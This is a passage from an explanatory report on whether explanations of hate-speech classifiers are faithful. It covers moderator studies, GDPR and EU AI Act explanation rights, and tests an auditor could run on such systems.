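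A user or regulator can't use average plausibility to distinguish the last two columns, because sensible highlights are common in both. The middle column is the greater danger when supervision changes little besides the top layer's attention, as Ferreira and colleagues found with BigBird.

A faithful explanation of a mistake may support the wrong label, because it shows the evidence that misled the model. This helps a developer fix the model, but it may persuade a moderator to accept the wrong label. Strout and colleagues leave open whether an explanation should offer the best support for a decision or give people reason to doubt it.

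### How explanations affect moderators

Reading an explanation can also affect moderators in ways unrelated to its accuracy. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, studied this with 283 online workers standing in for moderators, about half of them Asian. Each worker judged 12 tweets that a classifier had labelled as hateful, six of them wrongly.

One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights from LIME, and a third saw a counterfactual explanation, which was a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier no longer labeled hateful. The researchers wrote the edits by hand because the automatic ones they tried were poor. The classifier was trained on labels alone, so the experiment tests highlights as a format, not the effect of training on rationales.

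Participants rated six negative feelings from 1 to 5 before and after the task. The total rose by 3.4 points without explanations but only 1.7 with highlights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the whole tweet. That may spare moderators some distress, but it could lead them to miss the context that makes a post harmless.

Edited tweets raised Asian participants' negative feelings by 4.1 points and other participants' by 1.7. Asian participants also finished faster, in 257 seconds on average compared with 349. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a platform could therefore save money by assigning anti-Asian posts to Asian moderators, who would find the work most upsetting.

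The researchers also asked participants before and after the task how much they agreed with three biased statements about Asian people and countries. Agreement increased more with edited tweets than without explanations. With highlights, there was weaker evidence that agreement increased more among non-Asian participants than among Asian ones (p = 0.083). Several of the other results are barely statistically significant, and with five measures, three conditions and two groups, some could be due to chance.

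Nguyen and colleagues report that people judged tweets more accurately with highlights than with edits, but their averages, 47.6% and 46.5%, are too close together to match their stated effect size. Someone who accepted every flag would have scored 50%, so there is little sign that either format helped people catch the classifier's mistakes.

One edit shows how the needs of moderators and auditors can conflict. The original tweet called Chinese people cowards and ended with the hashtag "#ChineseVirus". Deleting only the hashtag changed the classifier's answer to "not hateful", although the insult remained. An auditor would learn that the decision depended on the hashtag, but a moderator might conclude that the insult was acceptable. Nguyen and colleagues think such edits could encourage stereotypes in this way.

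### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right broadly, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

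Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU considered what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), where a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

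The Court also said that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" (quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). Neither handing over the algorithm nor listing every step of the computation is enough.

The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation must be faithful. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that a short employment history lowered their score. The lender gives this reason because people find it convincing, but the score depended on the applicant's postcode. The explanation would be plausible but would not describe what the lender did, so it should not meet the GDPR's requirement. A faithful explanation that the applicant can't follow should not meet the requirement either.

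These duties were still in place in late October 2026, although the EU was considering changes to the GDPR. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop a planned change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It would next negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

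Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems for recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it doesn't have to be fully automated. Content moderation is not on the list, so the writer of a removed post would need to rely on other rules.

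The duty to explain falls on the deployer. The AI Act defines a deployer as whoever uses the system under their own authority, such as a bank (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A deployer who bought the system may have only the explanations its developer built in.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 but probably has little practical effect yet, because it depends on the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 but did not postpone Article 86.

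The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that uses an unchanged system from 2026 to reject someone in 2029 might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86, but the GDPR could still require one.

A false account of the system's role or of the main elements of the decision should not satisfy Article 86, however plausible it sounds. But the article does not specify how much detail an explanation needs. If a bank truthfully says that it rejected everyone with a score below 600, but does not say what lowered this applicant's score, it is unclear whether that would be enough.

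### Checks an auditor could ask for

A person who receives a plausible but false explanation usually can't test it, so enforcement depends on people with access to the system. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have given the European Commission's AI Office the power to order access to some AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms, and to order explanations of them. National bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation through market surveillance authorities. More developers and deployers are also allowed to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

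An auditor can't tell from documentation alone which words a classifier relies on, so they should ask to run the system. They should first test its decisions without relying on any explanation. They can compare false alarms and missed abuse across groups, then change the group mentioned in a post and see whether the decision changes. In this section's opening example, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" might remove the flag. Even if 300 such swaps changed no decisions, the true rate of changed decisions could still be about 1%.

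The next step is to test the explanations by deleting the highlighted words and, separately, the same number of random words. If deleting a highlighted word such as "idiot" affects the output no more than deleting a random word such as "match", the highlight is not a faithful explanation. The auditor should report these results for each group, even if a method such as Fair-REF has made the explanations equally plausible across groups.

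The developer should disclose which attribution method, if any, guided training, so that the auditor can compare its scores with those of an unrelated method.

The auditor needs separate samples of correct and incorrect decisions, and can ask reviewers who don't know the right label whether each explanation seems sensible. If 95% of the explanations for correct decisions seem sensible and 90% of those for incorrect decisions do too, moderators should not treat a sensible explanation as a sign that the classifier is right.

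If a developer claims that human rationales made the model fairer, the auditor should ask for two comparison models trained with the same data and settings, one using labels alone and the other using random highlights in place of the human ones. The developer should also provide records of who supplied the human highlights, what instructions they received and how the developer merged their answers.

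To handle individual complaints, the deployer should keep the input, the output and the version of the model that made the decision. Retraining can change which words influence a decision even when the label stays the same, so an explanation from a newer version may not describe the decision the person is challenging.
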